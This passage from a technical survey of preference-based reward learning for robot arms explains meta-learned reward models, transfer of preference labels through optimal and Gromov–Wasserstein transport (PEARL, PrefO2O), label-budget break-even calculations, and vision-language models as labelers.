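Some evidence also comes from real users. Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, had people demonstrate how they liked to work on a representative task. The researchers used these demonstrations to estimate how much each person cared about things like physical and mental effort. The estimates helped a robot anticipate what the same people would do when they assembled a model airplane. However, people gave demonstrations rather than comparisons, and these concerned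 how they liked to work, so the robot didn't have to infer that the goal was a finished airplane.

*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined what a model had learned from human labels on several robot-arm tasks. The model's preferences were most closely related to how much nearer the gripper got to the object, and next most closely to directness, the straight-line distance covered divided by the length of the path. (A gripper that ends up 30 centimetres from its starting point after travelling 40 scores 0.75.) Smoothness had the weakest relationship, though still a positive one. All three help the arm reach a door handle, but none determines whether it should then push or pull.

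### A reward model that adapts quickly

*Meta-learning* means training on many tasks so that the next one is quick to learn. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) applies this to reward models. It uses MAML, an algorithm from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), to search for starting weights $\psi$ from which a neural network becomes accurate on a new task after a few steps of training.

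Each round of pretraining has two updates. For every earlier task $i$, with its set of labels $D_i$, the *inner update* takes a trial step:

$$\psi_i' = \psi-\alpha\nabla_\psi \mathcal L(\psi,D_i)$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the usual cross-entropy loss on preference labels and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. The *outer update* then changes the starting weights to reduce the loss that remains after the trial steps:

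$$\psi \leftarrow \psi-\beta\nabla_\psi\sum_i \mathcal L(\psi_i',D_i)$$

where $\beta$ is another step size. Because $\psi_i'$ already contains a gradient, the outer update needs the gradient of a gradient. This takes more computation than ordinary training, but it accounts for how a change in the starting weights would alter the trial step.

The door tasks give a simple example. Suppose $g$ and $q$ are the only weights and, to keep the arithmetic easy, the loss is half the squared distance from the correct weights, which are $(1,1)$ for opening and $(-1,1)$ for closing. Pretraining on both tasks leads to $(0,1)$, which rewards smooth movement but neither opening nor closing the door. With $\alpha=0.5$, one step on labels for closing then gives $(-0.5,1)$. Without pretraining, the same step from $(0,0)$ gives only $(-0.5,0.5)$.

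Ordinary training on both tasks at once would find the same starting point here. The two methods can differ in a neural network, where the starting weights also affect how much a single step changes the predicted rewards.

After pretraining, the reward model goes into a loop much like PEBBLE's:

1. Every 5,000 steps in the main experiments, the system asks between 8 and 20 questions. After the first batch, it picks pairs on which three reward models disagree.
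2. It resets each reward model to the pretrained weights and adapts it to all the answers so far, in at most 40 steps. If the model still gets more than 5% of the answers wrong, ordinary training takes over.
3. It uses the new rewards to score the agent's stored experience, and the agent continues to learn.

When Hejna and Sadigh started from the pretrained weights but skipped the step 2 reset to them, the agent generally did better than PEBBLE but worse than with the full method.

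### Six new tasks with a twentieth of the labels

The main test used ten Meta-World tasks for pretraining and six different ones afterwards. A scripted teacher gave 200 labels each for closing a window and closing a door, 500 each for unlocking a door and pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping. The agents solved almost all of these tasks nearly every time. On every task except pressing a button, they ended up as good as agents trained on the hand-written reward. PEBBLE learned little from the same number of labels.

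Hejna and Sadigh describe this as a 20-fold reduction, but they chose that factor rather than measuring it. They set each label budget at a twentieth of what they took to be PEBBLE's maximum and found that this was enough. On three of the tasks, including sweeping, half that many labels gave nearly the same result. PEBBLE's budgets may also have been larger than necessary, and only three of the six tasks appear in the original PEBBLE experiments.

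One experiment tested the method on a running task in which only the target speed changed. The reward model was pretrained on ten target speeds between 0.25 and 2.75 metres per second, and the new target was 1.5. About 100 labels were enough to learn the new task, while PEBBLE performed far worse even with 1,000. This is an easy kind of transfer, because the new speed lies between two of the old ones.

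### People and a real robot arm

In the main test with human labels, one person who knew the benchmarks well trained agents on four tasks, giving between 36 and 100 answers per agent. The person trained four agents at a time, two with each method. On the window-closing task, where PEBBLE failed completely, the person gave 64 answers per agent, or 256 in total. This took about 45 minutes, or 10.5 seconds per answer including waiting time.

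Choosing questions by disagreement often produced pairs of clips that looked identical to a person. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let people skip questions, and in the window and door tasks they chose the first half of the pairs at random. On those two tasks, the labeller skipped fewer questions from the pretrained method than from PEBBLE, and agreed with the benchmark's reward more often on the pretrained method's questions. Pretraining probably made the questions easier by leading the agent to interact with objects sooner. A person can compare an open window with a closed one more easily than two slightly different arm positions.

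Pretraining helped less with closing a door, where PEBBLE made some progress without it. A robot arm can shut a door by slamming into it, but the pretrained reward encouraged the agent to grasp the handle first. The researchers suspect that this hurt the agent's performance. If so, even a sensible preference about how to do one task can hurt performance on a new one.

In a smaller test, four people each gave 48 answers per method to teach a simulated two-jointed arm to reach a target. The pretrained method did better for all four. Its performance began to fall when fewer than 75% of a person's answers agreed with the benchmark. All four were familiar with robot learning, so the test is weak evidence about the general public.

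The researchers also tried the pretrained method on a real Franka Panda arm, after training in simulation with scripted labels. For two reaching targets, the arm stopped an average of 6.1 and 5.6 centimetres away, compared with 10.5 and 12.9 for PEBBLE. When it had to push a block to one of two places, the average errors were 18.8 and 5.6 centimetres, compared with 28.0 and 17.3. But all of these averages miss the paper's thresholds for success, which are 2.5 centimetres for reaching and 5 for pushing.

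### Ten questions to identify a goal

If the new task belongs to a known family, an algorithm can use answers to preference questions to identify it. *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) pretrains a single policy for many goals, which takes a list of numbers specifying the goal as input. It also trains a network to predict which of two runs is better for a given goal. On a new task, the algorithm draws a pool of candidate goals, asks ten questions, and picks the candidate that conflicts with the fewest answers.

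Because people make mistakes, the algorithm assumes that up to two of the ten answers are wrong. It weights each candidate by the number of ways the remaining mistakes could still occur. With six questions left, a candidate that conflicts with none of the answers so far has a weight of $1+6+15=22$. One conflict reduces this to $1+6=7$, two to 1, and three to 0. The algorithm then asks the question whose two possible answers split the total weight most evenly. This worked better than discarding candidates at the first conflict when a scripted teacher gave the wrong answer 20% of the time, and equally well when the teacher made no mistakes.

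In some tasks, a simulated robot must run either forwards or backwards, a reversal like opening and closing a door. Labels copied from one direction to the other would be mostly wrong, but one correct answer is enough to tell the two directions apart. If each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that six or more out of ten are wrong is only 0.6%.

Ren and colleagues also tested the method with human answers, 6.2% of which were wrong. The comparisons were easier than usual because the person saw the robot's path on a flat plot next to the intended direction. They tested only the new method this way, so the test doesn't show an advantage over other methods.

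Hejna and Sadigh expected methods that adapt the policy to need more labels than methods that adapt the reward. Ten labels is fewer than they used in any of their own experiments, but the tasks here were also much more alike. The robot's body and surroundings stayed the same, and only the direction, speed or target changed.

*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) gives a transformer the new task's preference data as part of its input. The transformer has already trained on many tasks, and it adapts to the new one without any change to its weights.

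### Where the pretraining labels came from

Later papers disagree about how many labels Hejna and Sadigh used for pretraining. Liu and colleagues put the number at 1.5 million, while Wang and colleagues write that the method assumes roughly ten thousand labels across ten tasks. The original paper's appendix settles the matter. Each of the ten Meta-World tasks came in 25 variations, with objects in different positions, and each variation had 6,000 labelled pairs:

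$$10\times 25\times 6{,}000 = 1{,}500{,}000$$

So 1.5 million is correct. The figure of ten thousand doesn't fit the paper's other experiments either. The smallest of them, with the two-jointed arm, used 4,000 labels for each of 12 targets, or 48,000 in total.

All of these labels came from a scripted teacher rather than a person, and most of the Meta-World clips came from scripted controllers that could already do the tasks. The experiment therefore shows how to reduce the number of labels needed on a new task when somebody has already written rewards and controllers for ten other tasks.

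That requirement is awkward for a method meant to replace hand-written rewards. Hejna and Sadigh suggest avoiding part of it by assuming that a controller trained for a task performs that task better than controllers trained for other tasks. This needs no reward function, but they didn't test it.

### How many new tasks repay the pretraining

If a program can supply the pretraining labels for free, the method saves human effort from the first new task. If people have to supply them, 1.5 million labels at 4 seconds each take about 1,667 hours, or 42 working weeks. Let $P$ be the number of pretraining labels, $B$ the number a new task needs without pretraining, and $n$ the number it needs with pretraining. The number of new tasks needed to break even is

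$$N=\frac{P}{B-n}$$

With a 20-fold reduction on each task, this gives:

| New task | Labels without pretraining | Labels with pretraining | Saving | New tasks to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a window or a door | 4,000 | 200 | 3,800 | 395 |
| Unlocking a door or pressing a button | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 | 158 |
| Opening a drawer | 20,000 | 1,000 | 19,000 | 79 |
| Sweeping | 50,000 | 2,500 | 47,500 | 32 |
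| Average of the six tasks | 16,333 | 817 | 15,517 | 97 |

With a typical mixture of these tasks, pretraining would start to save labels after about 97 new tasks. The drawer figure is slightly pessimistic, because Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE at least 25,000 labels for that task.

The result depends heavily on the alternative. STAR, the 2025 method from the previous section, reached 81% success at sweeping with 4,000 labels. Measured against STAR, the saving on that task falls from 47,500 labels to 1,500, and it would take 1,000 such tasks to break even. (The comparison is a little unfair to pretraining, since STAR's success rate was lower.)

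A robot manufacturer would have more reason to pretrain the reward model than a single owner, because it could do so once and install the model in every robot. Each owner would then give about 817 answers per new task, which takes 54 minutes at 4 seconds each. Without pretraining, answering would take about 18 hours.

Pretraining might also work with far fewer than 1.5 million labels, but Hejna and Sadigh didn't vary the number. If 100 labels per variation were enough, the total would be 25,000, and the labels saved on two average tasks would offset that.

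### A retest with 300 earlier labels

In a 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues tested the method with a number of labels that people could realistically give. They used 100 human labels for each earlier task (three in the Meta-World experiments) and another 100 for the new task. They report that the method "performs poorly across the board", but they show only learning curves, not exact success rates.

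The small number of labels on the new task can't be the whole explanation, because in 2022, 100 scripted labels were almost enough for closing a window, a task the retest also included. But pretraining in the retest used only 300 labels instead of 1.5 million, and three tasks instead of 250 variations of ten tasks.

The small number of tasks may matter as much as the small number of labels. When the new task was opening a door, the earlier tasks came from a list of four (closing a drawer, closing a window, pressing a button and sweeping), none of which involves opening anything. In the simple door example, pretraining only on closing gives starting weights of $(-1,1)$. One step towards opening then leads to $(0,1)$, where pretraining on both opening and closing would have started.

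Switching from scripted to human labels could also have hurt performance, and Wang and colleagues had less reason to tune this method than their own, which uses no labels on the new task. They didn't train an agent from scratch on the same 100 human labels, so it is unclear whether the small amount of pretraining improved performance a little, made no difference or hurt it.

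## Transfer experiments with no labels on the new task

Hejna and Sadigh's method needs fewer answers about a new task, but still needs some. Liu and colleagues in 2024 and Wang and colleagues in 2026 tried to do without any. Their algorithms match behaviour on the new task to behaviour that somebody has already compared, then copy its labels to the new behaviour. Both do the matching with a form of *optimal transport*, which is easier to understand first in a single task.

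### Ten labels for one task

Optimal transport looks for the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand has to move and how far. Here the sand is weight spread evenly over a set of clips. If $c(x_i,y_j)$ is the distance between labelled clip $x_i$ and unlabelled clip $y_j$, and $T_{ij}$ is the weight that moves from one to the other, the best plan minimises

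$$\sum_{i,j} c(x_i,y_j)\,T_{ij}$$

The plan must move all the weight from the labelled clips and divide it equally among the unlabelled ones. The more weight moves between two clips, the more strongly they are matched. Finding the exact plan is slow for large sets, so most solvers add a small penalty that favours spreading the weight out. This is faster, but it makes the matches slightly less sharp.

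Luu and colleagues use optimal transport to turn ten labelled pairs into thousands. A video network, pretrained on footage of people doing everyday activities, converts each clip into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists is the cost. The algorithm then takes one unlabelled pair at a time and scores it:

$$S(y_1,y_2)=\sum_{i,j}R_{ij}\,\big(T_{i1}T_{j2}-T_{i2}T_{j1}\big)$$

where $R_{ij}$ is 1 if the person preferred $x_j$ to $x_i$, −1 if they preferred $x_i$, and 0 if they never compared the two.

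With only two new clips, this formula amounts to counting the labelled pairs in favour of each. The ten labelled pairs contain 20 clips, and each new clip has to receive half the total weight, so about ten labelled clips go to each. If the winner of a labelled pair goes to $y_2$ and the loser to $y_1$, the pair counts for $y_2$. If they go the other way, it counts for $y_1$, and if both go to the same clip, it counts for neither. Suppose seven pairs count for $y_2$, one counts for $y_1$ and two count for neither. After normalisation, the score is $(7-1)/10=0.6$ in favour of $y_2$. On robot-arm tasks, Luu and colleagues dropped new pairs that scored below a threshold of 0.35 to 0.45, so they would keep this pair.

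Because the labelled clips are split evenly, the vote only compares the two new clips with each other. If both show the arm missing the drawer, each still receives about ten labelled clips, and the one that looks slightly more like the successes wins the vote.

The inferred labels agreed with a scripted teacher between 67.0% of the time (sweeping a puck into a hole) and 98.8% (practice recordings of a two-legged walker). The paper also reports how agents do on the same recordings with deliberately wrong rewards, which makes it possible to see how much the labels contribute. These are average success rates over four Meta-World tasks:

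| Reward used for training | Success |
|---|---|
| Learned from ten scripted labels | 31.0% |
| Hand-written reward with its sign reversed | 34.2% |
| Zero everywhere | 51.4% |
| Learned from ten scripted labels plus the inferred ones | 67.6% |
| Hand-written reward | 71.0% |
| Learned from scripted labels for all pairs | 73.1% |

(The paper prints 80.1% for the last row, but its four entries average 73.1%.)

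With only ten labels, the agent did worse than it would have with no reward at all. The inferred labels closed about four-fifths of the performance gap between no reward and the hand-written reward. In tests on a real robot arm, a person answered five questions about lifting a banana and ten about opening a drawer. Adding inferred labels raised the success rate from five in ten attempts on both tasks to eight in ten for the banana and seven in ten for the drawer.

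The matching also still works when the clips look different. Luu and colleagues changed the lighting, textures and backgrounds in the unlabelled clips of two tasks but not in the labelled ones, and average success stayed between 73.6% and 81.6%, compared with 77.6% before. Changing the task is a bigger problem. A clip of an arm pressing a button probably looks more like one of the same arm failing to press it than one of an arm opening a window. The distance between clips from different tasks mostly reflects which objects are on the table.

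### Matching clips from two tasks

The *Gromov–Wasserstein distance* avoids comparing clips across tasks. It compares distances within one task to distances within the other, and looks for the plan that makes them agree best:

$$\min_T \sum_{i,i',j,j'}\big|d_s(x_i,x_{i'})-d_t(y_j,y_{j'})\big|^2\,T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}$$

Here $d_s$ is the distance between two clips from the source task and $d_t$ the distance between two clips from the target task. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are close together, their partners should be too.

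In a small example, three clips from a button task show the arm twitching (clip 1), hovering near the button (clip 2) and pressing it (clip 3). Clips 1 and 2 are 1 unit apart, 2 and 3 are 2 apart, and 1 and 3 are 3 apart. Three unlabelled clips from a window task show the arm twitching (a), hovering near the handle (b) and opening the window (c), with the same distances between them. Matching 1 with a, 2 with b and 3 with c makes every distance agree, so the sum is 0. If the order is reversed, so that 1 matches c and 3 matches a, two of the three distances are off by 1 and the sum is $4/9$. The algorithm picks the first matching using only these distances, without any description of what the clips show.

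PEARL, the method by Liu and colleagues, then transfers the labels. Let $z(x_i,x_{i'})$ be 1 if the second clip of a source pair is better and 0 if the first is. The score for a target pair is

$$z(y_j,y_{j'})=\sum_i\sum_{i'\neq i}T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}\,z(x_i,x_{i'})$$

so each source pair counts in proportion to how well both its clips match. Suppose the solver blurs the plan a little, and each source clip sends 80% of its weight to its proper partner and 10% to each of the others. Each clip has a total weight of one third, so the entries of $T$ are 0.267 for partners and 0.033 otherwise. For the pair (a, b), the source pairs in which the second clip is better contribute

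$$0.267\times0.267+0.267\times0.033+0.033\times0.033\approx0.081$$

These scores are always small, so PEARL rescales them to run from 0 to 1 and then sets everything above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0:

| Target pair | Score | Rescaled | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0.081 | 0.91 | b is better |
| a, c | 0.089 | 1.00 | c is better |
| b, c | 0.081 | 0.91 | c is better |
| b, a | 0.011 | 0.09 | b is better |
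| c, a | 0.003 | 0.00 | c is better |
| c, b | 0.011 | 0.09 | c is better |

All six labels are correct, but the last two steps throw away any information about how good the match was. If each clip had sent only 34% of its weight to its partner and 33% to each of the others, rescaling would have stretched these tiny differences and produced the same six labels.

### The same match in reverse

The window example worked because the distances were lopsided. If three clips from each task instead sit at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, with the worst at 0 and the best at 2, the distances within each task are 1, 1 and 2. Reversing the order leaves these distances unchanged, so they can't show which end is good. Matching 0 with 0, 1 with 1 and 2 with 2 gives a perfect score and makes every transferred label right, but matching 0 with 2, 1 with 1 and 2 with 0 gives the same score and makes every label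 wrong.

This is a general property of the method. According to the textbook *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025), Gromov–Wasserstein cannot distinguish two sets that differ only by a transformation that preserves distances and weights, such as a rotation or reflection. *Revisiting invariances and introducing priors in Gromov-Wasserstein distances* (2023) notes that many such transformations can exist and that some are less desirable than others. One that reverses the order of preference is among the least desirable.

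An optimiser can't settle the question either. Averaging the two perfect matches gives a poor one, so the best plans are separate local minima. Houry, Feydy and Vialard (2026), in *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms*, observe that such minima encode the symmetries of the matching problem. PEARL's solver starts from a plan in which every clip matches every other equally. If the distances were exactly symmetric, the plan would never move towards either perfect match. Real clips are never exactly symmetric, so small accidental differences would push the plan towards one of them, and the threshold would then turn the result into firm labels.

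The problem had come up in robotics before PEARL. *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (2021) used the same distance to train one simulated body from another's demonstration. It proves that the method recovers the best policy only up to such transformations, and suggests running it from several random starting points to find the right policy. That works if someone can recognise the right policy, but anyone who compares the results and chooses the better behaviour is giving a preference label on the new task.

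### What PEARL had to work with

In PEARL's experiments, Liu and colleagues used only six labels for each Meta-World source task. They took four clips, two from a controller that could do the task and two from random behaviour, and had a program label every possible pair. For the target task, the algorithm sorts the recorded clips into two clusters, draws two clips from each, matches these four to the four source clips, and transfers the labels. It repeats this until it has between 100 and 1,000 labels, depending on the task.

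With two good and two bad clips in each task, the algorithm can also use how much the clips within each group resemble each other. Suppose the two good button clips are 1 unit apart and the two bad ones are 3 apart, while in the window task the good clips are 1.5 apart and the bad ones 2.5. Suppose also that all distances between good and bad clips are equal. The squared differences add up to $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$ for the correct match and $1.5^2+1.5^2=4.5$ for the reversed one, so the algorithm chooses correctly. If the good window clips were 2.5 apart and the bad ones 1.5, the two sums would swap, and every label comparing a good clip with a bad one would be wrong.

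So in this simplified case, the labels are correct if good behaviour is more uniform than bad behaviour in both tasks, or less uniform in both. This condition is often plausible, because there are usually more ways to fail than to succeed, and it may explain why PEARL does better than chance. But it depends on how the clips were collected and has little to do with people's preferences. For example, a stuck arm that fails in exactly the same way every time would break the pattern.

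More source labels wouldn't help with this. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of source clips from 4 to 16 on two pairs of tasks, the number of labelled pairs of clips rose from 6 to 120, but average label accuracy stayed at 81.8%.

### Rewards with error bars

Since many transferred labels are wrong, PEARL also changes the reward model. For each step it predicts a mean reward $\hat r$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and draws sample rewards

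$$\beta=\hat r+\sigma\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise. The loss is the usual cross-entropy calculated from the means, plus a smaller term (with a weight of 0.1 for most task pairs) calculated from the samples. The network could shrink the second term by setting every $\sigma$ close to zero, so a penalty applies when the uncertainty falls below a set level. The idea is that one reversed label should not change the reward as violently as it can when the reward is a single number.

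Agents trained on transferred labels succeeded about 71% of the time with an ordinary reward model and 78.1% with this one. Almost half of the improvement came from one target task, closing a door.

### Results on ten pairs of tasks

Over ten pairs of source and target tasks, 74.9% of the transferred labels agreed with the scripted teacher. The 78.1% success rate compares with 83.8% for agents trained on scripted labels for the target task itself. Eight of the pairs came from Meta-World:

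| Target task | Source task | Label accuracy | Success, transferred labels | Success, scripted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a window | Pressing a button | 87.0% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Opening a window | Closing a faucet | 87.0% | 88.8% | 89.2% |
| Closing a door | Pressing a button | 78.0% | 78.4% | 94.8% |
| Closing a door | Closing a faucet | 72.0% | 86.4% | 94.8% |
| Opening a drawer | Pressing a button | 76.6% | 84.0% | 96.6% |
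| Opening a drawer | Closing a faucet | 77.0% | 90.8% | 96.6% |
| Sweeping | Pressing a button | 69.5% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Sweeping | Closing a faucet | 68.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |

The other two pairs came from Robomimic, a collection of recordings in which people steer a simulated arm. With labels from the task of fitting a square nut onto a rod, the agent lifted a cube 74.4% of the time, compared with 68.8% with scripted labels.

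These results are good for six source labels, and much better than those from copying labels between similar-looking clips. But results on the door task were unreliable. With labels from the button task and an ordinary reward model, average success was 59.6% with a standard deviation of 49.1 points over five runs. A spread that wide means some runs closed the door nearly every time and others almost never. The new reward model reduced the standard deviation to 29.5 points.

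Liu and colleagues attribute the variation to randomness in reinforcement learning and to the lack of labels on the target task. A reversed match would also produce all-or-nothing results, especially if a run used the same four source clips throughout. The paper reports only one accuracy figure for each pair of tasks, so we can't tell whether the labels were wrong in the runs that failed.

The target recordings are a bigger concern. They came from PEBBLE agents that had learned the target tasks from scripted labels (2,000 each for the window and the door, 4,000 for the drawer and 8,000 for sweeping). PEARL's reward model never used those labels, but it learned from recordings of the behaviour they had produced. Someone with no labels for the new task wouldn't have these recordings either. Without results for a reward of zero, it is hard to tell how much the recordings alone contributed. They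 can't explain everything, though, because copying labels between similar clips gave low scores, which shows that bad labels can ruin the outcome.

### Does similarity between tasks predict success?

The PEARL paper argues in an appendix that labels transfer better between similar tasks. It measures how different two tasks are by a reconstruction error and by the distance between the tasks' representations in neural networks trained to compress their data. Label accuracy correlates with the first measure at −0.43 and with the second at −0.67, so accuracy tends to fall as the tasks become less alike.

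The conclusion is plausible, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. Accuracy depended mostly on the target task. Changing the source from button to faucet made no difference for the window, and changed accuracy by only 0.4 points for the drawer and 1.1 for sweeping. The eight Meta-World pairs are therefore closer to four independent observations, and some targets may simply have clips that are easier to sort. The source clearly mattered only for the door, where accuracy was 78.0% from the button and 72.0% from the faucet, and there the two similarity measures rank the two sources differently.

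Both measures also leave out preferences. Opening and closing the same door would be rated very similar on either measure, because the arm, the door and most of the movements are the same, but the preference labels would mostly be opposite.

Liu and colleagues report that PEARL does worse when the tasks are very different, such as the running and hopping tasks in a standard offline benchmark, but they give no figures. They also require the source and target tasks to have the same actions. Luu and colleagues overstate this requirement when they say the states must be identical too, because the nut and cube tasks have states of different sizes. The formula doesn't require the states or the actions to match, because it only compares clips from the same task.

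### A shared space for preferences

PEARL measures distances between raw lists of states and actions. Wang and colleagues argue that these distances reflect the task more than the quality of the behaviour. Their method, PrefO2O, first learns a representation in which tasks look alike. It has two phases, and the first uses only labelled pairs from the source tasks:

1. A small network for each task converts its states and actions to a common format. A shared network then turns each clip into a list of numbers.
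2. For each labelled pair, the algorithm subtracts one clip's list from the other's. A second network, a *variational autoencoder*, compresses this difference into a shorter list, the *preference vector*, and learns to rebuild the difference from it.
3. Training pushes the preference vectors from all source tasks towards the same average and spread, so that they no longer show which task they came from. They must still predict which clip the person preferred.
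4. A reward model learns from the same labels, with the shared clip representation as its input.

In the second phase, the agent practises the new task in a loop like PEBBLE's, but no one answers any questions. The reward model starts from its pretrained weights. At intervals, the algorithm computes preference vectors for pairs of new clips and matches them to the stored ones with Gromov–Wasserstein. Each new pair then gets the label with the most weight in the matching.

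Unlike PEARL, PrefO2O gives each label a confidence score, which is the product of two numbers. The first is the share of weight behind the winning label. The second is $e^{-D/\bar D}$, where $D$ is the autoencoder's error in rebuilding the new pair's difference and $\bar D$ is its average error on source pairs. A large error suggests that the pair is unlike anything in the source tasks.

Suppose 70% of a new pair's weight comes from source pairs in which the first clip was better. If the rebuilding error is average, the label gets a weight of $0.7\times e^{-1}\approx0.26$ in the loss. If the error is three times the average, the weight falls to $0.7\times e^{-3}\approx0.03$, so the label has little effect on training. The algorithm starts with mostly familiar pairs and includes more unfamiliar ones as training goes on.

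The confidence weights don't solve the reversal problem, because a perfectly reversed match gets the same confidence as a correct one. PrefO2O is even more vulnerable in one respect, because swapping the clips in a pair reverses the sign of their difference. If the preference vectors flipped in the same way, reversing all of them would make every label wrong but leave every distance between them unchanged. Ordinary optimal transport would detect the reversal, because it compares positions and the vectors already share a space. PrefO2O has some protection from its pretrained reward model, which starts with the direction of preference learned from the source tasks.

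### Three hundred human labels and no new ones

Wang and colleagues collected their source labels from people, which makes their test more realistic than PEARL's. Graduate students and staff with some experience of robot arms gave 100 labels per source task, or 300 for each Meta-World target. The targets were five Meta-World tasks, two tasks from Robosuite (another simulator for robot arms) and one walking task, whose sources were standing and running.

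PrefO2O matched or sometimes beat both agents trained on scripted labels for the target task and agents trained directly on the hand-written reward. Wang and colleagues attribute this to PrefO2O starting with some information about what people like, whereas the other agents start with an untrained reward model or policy.

When the source labels came from a different robot, performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. This is probably the most useful result for anyone who wants to reuse answers, since robots get replaced. Using one source task usually gave worse results than using three, but some came close.

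Removing the shared space hurt performance more consistently than removing any other part tested. Without the pretrained reward model, the agent learned more slowly at first but caught up on several tasks, so the transferred labels alone evidently provide much of what the agent needs. Removing the measures for unfamiliar pairs made little difference on easier tasks but more on stacking cubes and walking. No variant kept the pretrained reward model but dropped the transferred labels, so we don't know how well the reward model would work without them.

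Wang and colleagues also trained agents in simulation and ran them on a real arm, with ten attempts per task:

| Task | PrefO2O | PEARL |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking one cube on another | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Picking up an object and placing it in a container | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The combined results are 13 successes in 20 attempts against 3, too large a gap to be luck in the attempts. Luck in training is harder to rule out. The real-arm experiment also didn't include an agent trained on labels from the target task for comparison.

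Wang and colleagues also changed PEARL's training conditions, moving it from fixed recordings to online training with the same learning system as PrefO2O. They call the result an enhanced version. They padded shorter state and action lists with zeros so that inputs from different robots would have the same length. The padding can't have harmed the matching, because it leaves all distances within a task unchanged. The move to online training may well have harmed it, because PEARL's original recordings came from trained agents and contained both good and bad behaviour to sort into clusters, while an agent that has just started learning produces almost nothing but bad clips.

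In the experiments with different robots, PrefO2O kept most of its label accuracy, while PEARL's fell to what the paper calls a small fraction of its earlier level. Random guessing would be right about half the time on pairs with a clear winner, so such a low accuracy would suggest that many of PEARL's matches were reversed. But accuracy fell similarly for a baseline in which a vision-language model labels the target clips directly. That baseline uses no source labels, so a different source robot shouldn't affect it. Something else must have changed between the two sets of experiments, and without knowing what, it is hard to interpret PrefO2O's lead in this setting.

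### What the source tasks cannot supply

Wang and colleagues assume that the source and target tasks are related, such as tasks that all involve moving objects with an arm, and that people judge them in similar ways. PEARL depends on much the same assumption. The benchmarks suit it unusually well. When the target task was opening a door, none of the source tasks showed that a door should be open, but they may not have needed to, because the door starts closed and an agent that has learned to approach an object and move it will tend to open it.

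One of the paper's examples fits this explanation. PrefO2O matched a sweeping pair to a door pair because the better clip in both pairs was the one in which the arm engaged with the object. A door that starts half open would be a much harder test, because moving it in either direction would look like progress.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot supply a preference that none of the source tasks involved. Suppose the earlier labels all come from tasks with buttons and drawers, where squeezing hard does no damage, and the new task is to pick up an egg. None of those labels favours a gentle grip. The confidence weights might reduce the influence of wrong labels on unfamiliar clips, but they couldn't supply the right ones. If a firm grip looks much like a gentle one in the recorded states, the weights wouldn't reduce that influence either.

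A few answers about the new task would supply the missing preference. PEARL doesn't use labels from the new task to check for reversed matches, but Liu and colleagues tried adding some to the transferred labels. On the window task, training on 5 scripted labels and 95 transferred ones led to a higher success rate than training on 100 scripted labels.

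## Labels from models and rules instead of people

A *vision-language model*, which takes in pictures and text and replies in text, can be used instead of a person to provide the labels that a new task still needs. Given the instruction "open the drawer" and two pictures, one of the drawer shut and one of it half open, the model can pick the second. Its choice is then used in training as an ordinary preference label. If this worked on every task, nobody would need to save labels or transfer them.

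### How a model answers a comparison

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, credit earlier work with the first rewards from language models, in text-based tasks. Another system, Motif, had a language model compare written descriptions of situations in the game NetHack. RL-VLM-F replaced the descriptions with camera images, which helps with things like cloth that are hard to describe in words. It works as follows:

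1. The agent practises and stores a picture of each state it reaches.
2. At intervals, the system draws 40 to 100 pairs of pictures at random. For each pair, it asks the vision-language model what the pictures show and whether they differ in terms of the goal.
3. A second prompt includes the model's reply and asks for a single number: 0 if the first picture is closer to the goal, 1 if the second is, and −1 if the reply is unsure or found no difference.
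4. The system drops the −1 pairs, fits the reward model to the rest with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and rescores the agent's stored experience, as PEBBLE does.

Only the description of the goal changes from task to task. Each "clip" in the experiments is a single image, so the method needs tasks where one image shows the agent's progress.

The seven test tasks were balancing a pole, three Meta-World tasks (opening a drawer, pushing a football into a goal, sweeping a cube into a hole), folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water. The query limit ranged from 500 for the cloth, because of a usage quota on GPT-4V, to 20,000 for each Meta-World task. On every task except folding the cloth, the agents did at least as well as agents trained on scripted labels.

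They did better on the sweeping task. Wang, Sun and colleagues suspect this is because the benchmark's reward includes points for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary for pushing it into a hole. But their goal description, "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole", was practically a reward formula in English. Other descriptions, such as "to open the drawer", left more for the model to interpret.

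Asking the model to score each picture from 0 to 1, instead of comparing two pictures, worked worse on every task. On the drawer task, the learned reward stayed at zero, probably because most of the scores were 0. A comparison can still provide information when both pictures are far from the goal.

The paper shows label accuracy only in charts, with pairs sorted by the difference in progress within each pair. Correct labels outnumbered wrong ones on every task, and accuracy generally rose with that difference. But conditions were favourable in the Meta-World tasks, where the researchers started the gripper near the object, centred the camera on the object, and made the robot invisible in the pictures. Because the robot is invisible, the labels can't depend on how the arm moves, such as whether it eases a drawer open or yanks it.

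### Pooled programs and a trained judge

*PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses language models without pictures. Ten copies of GPT-4o each write a program that scores a whole clip from its recorded states and actions. The programs use different criteria and weights, so the system has to combine their scores. For each program, it turns the scores of the two clips being compared into shares of their sum, then sets some belief aside as undecided, with more set aside when the shares are close. It then merges the beliefs from all the programs using a standard rule for combining evidence from Dempster–Shafer theory.

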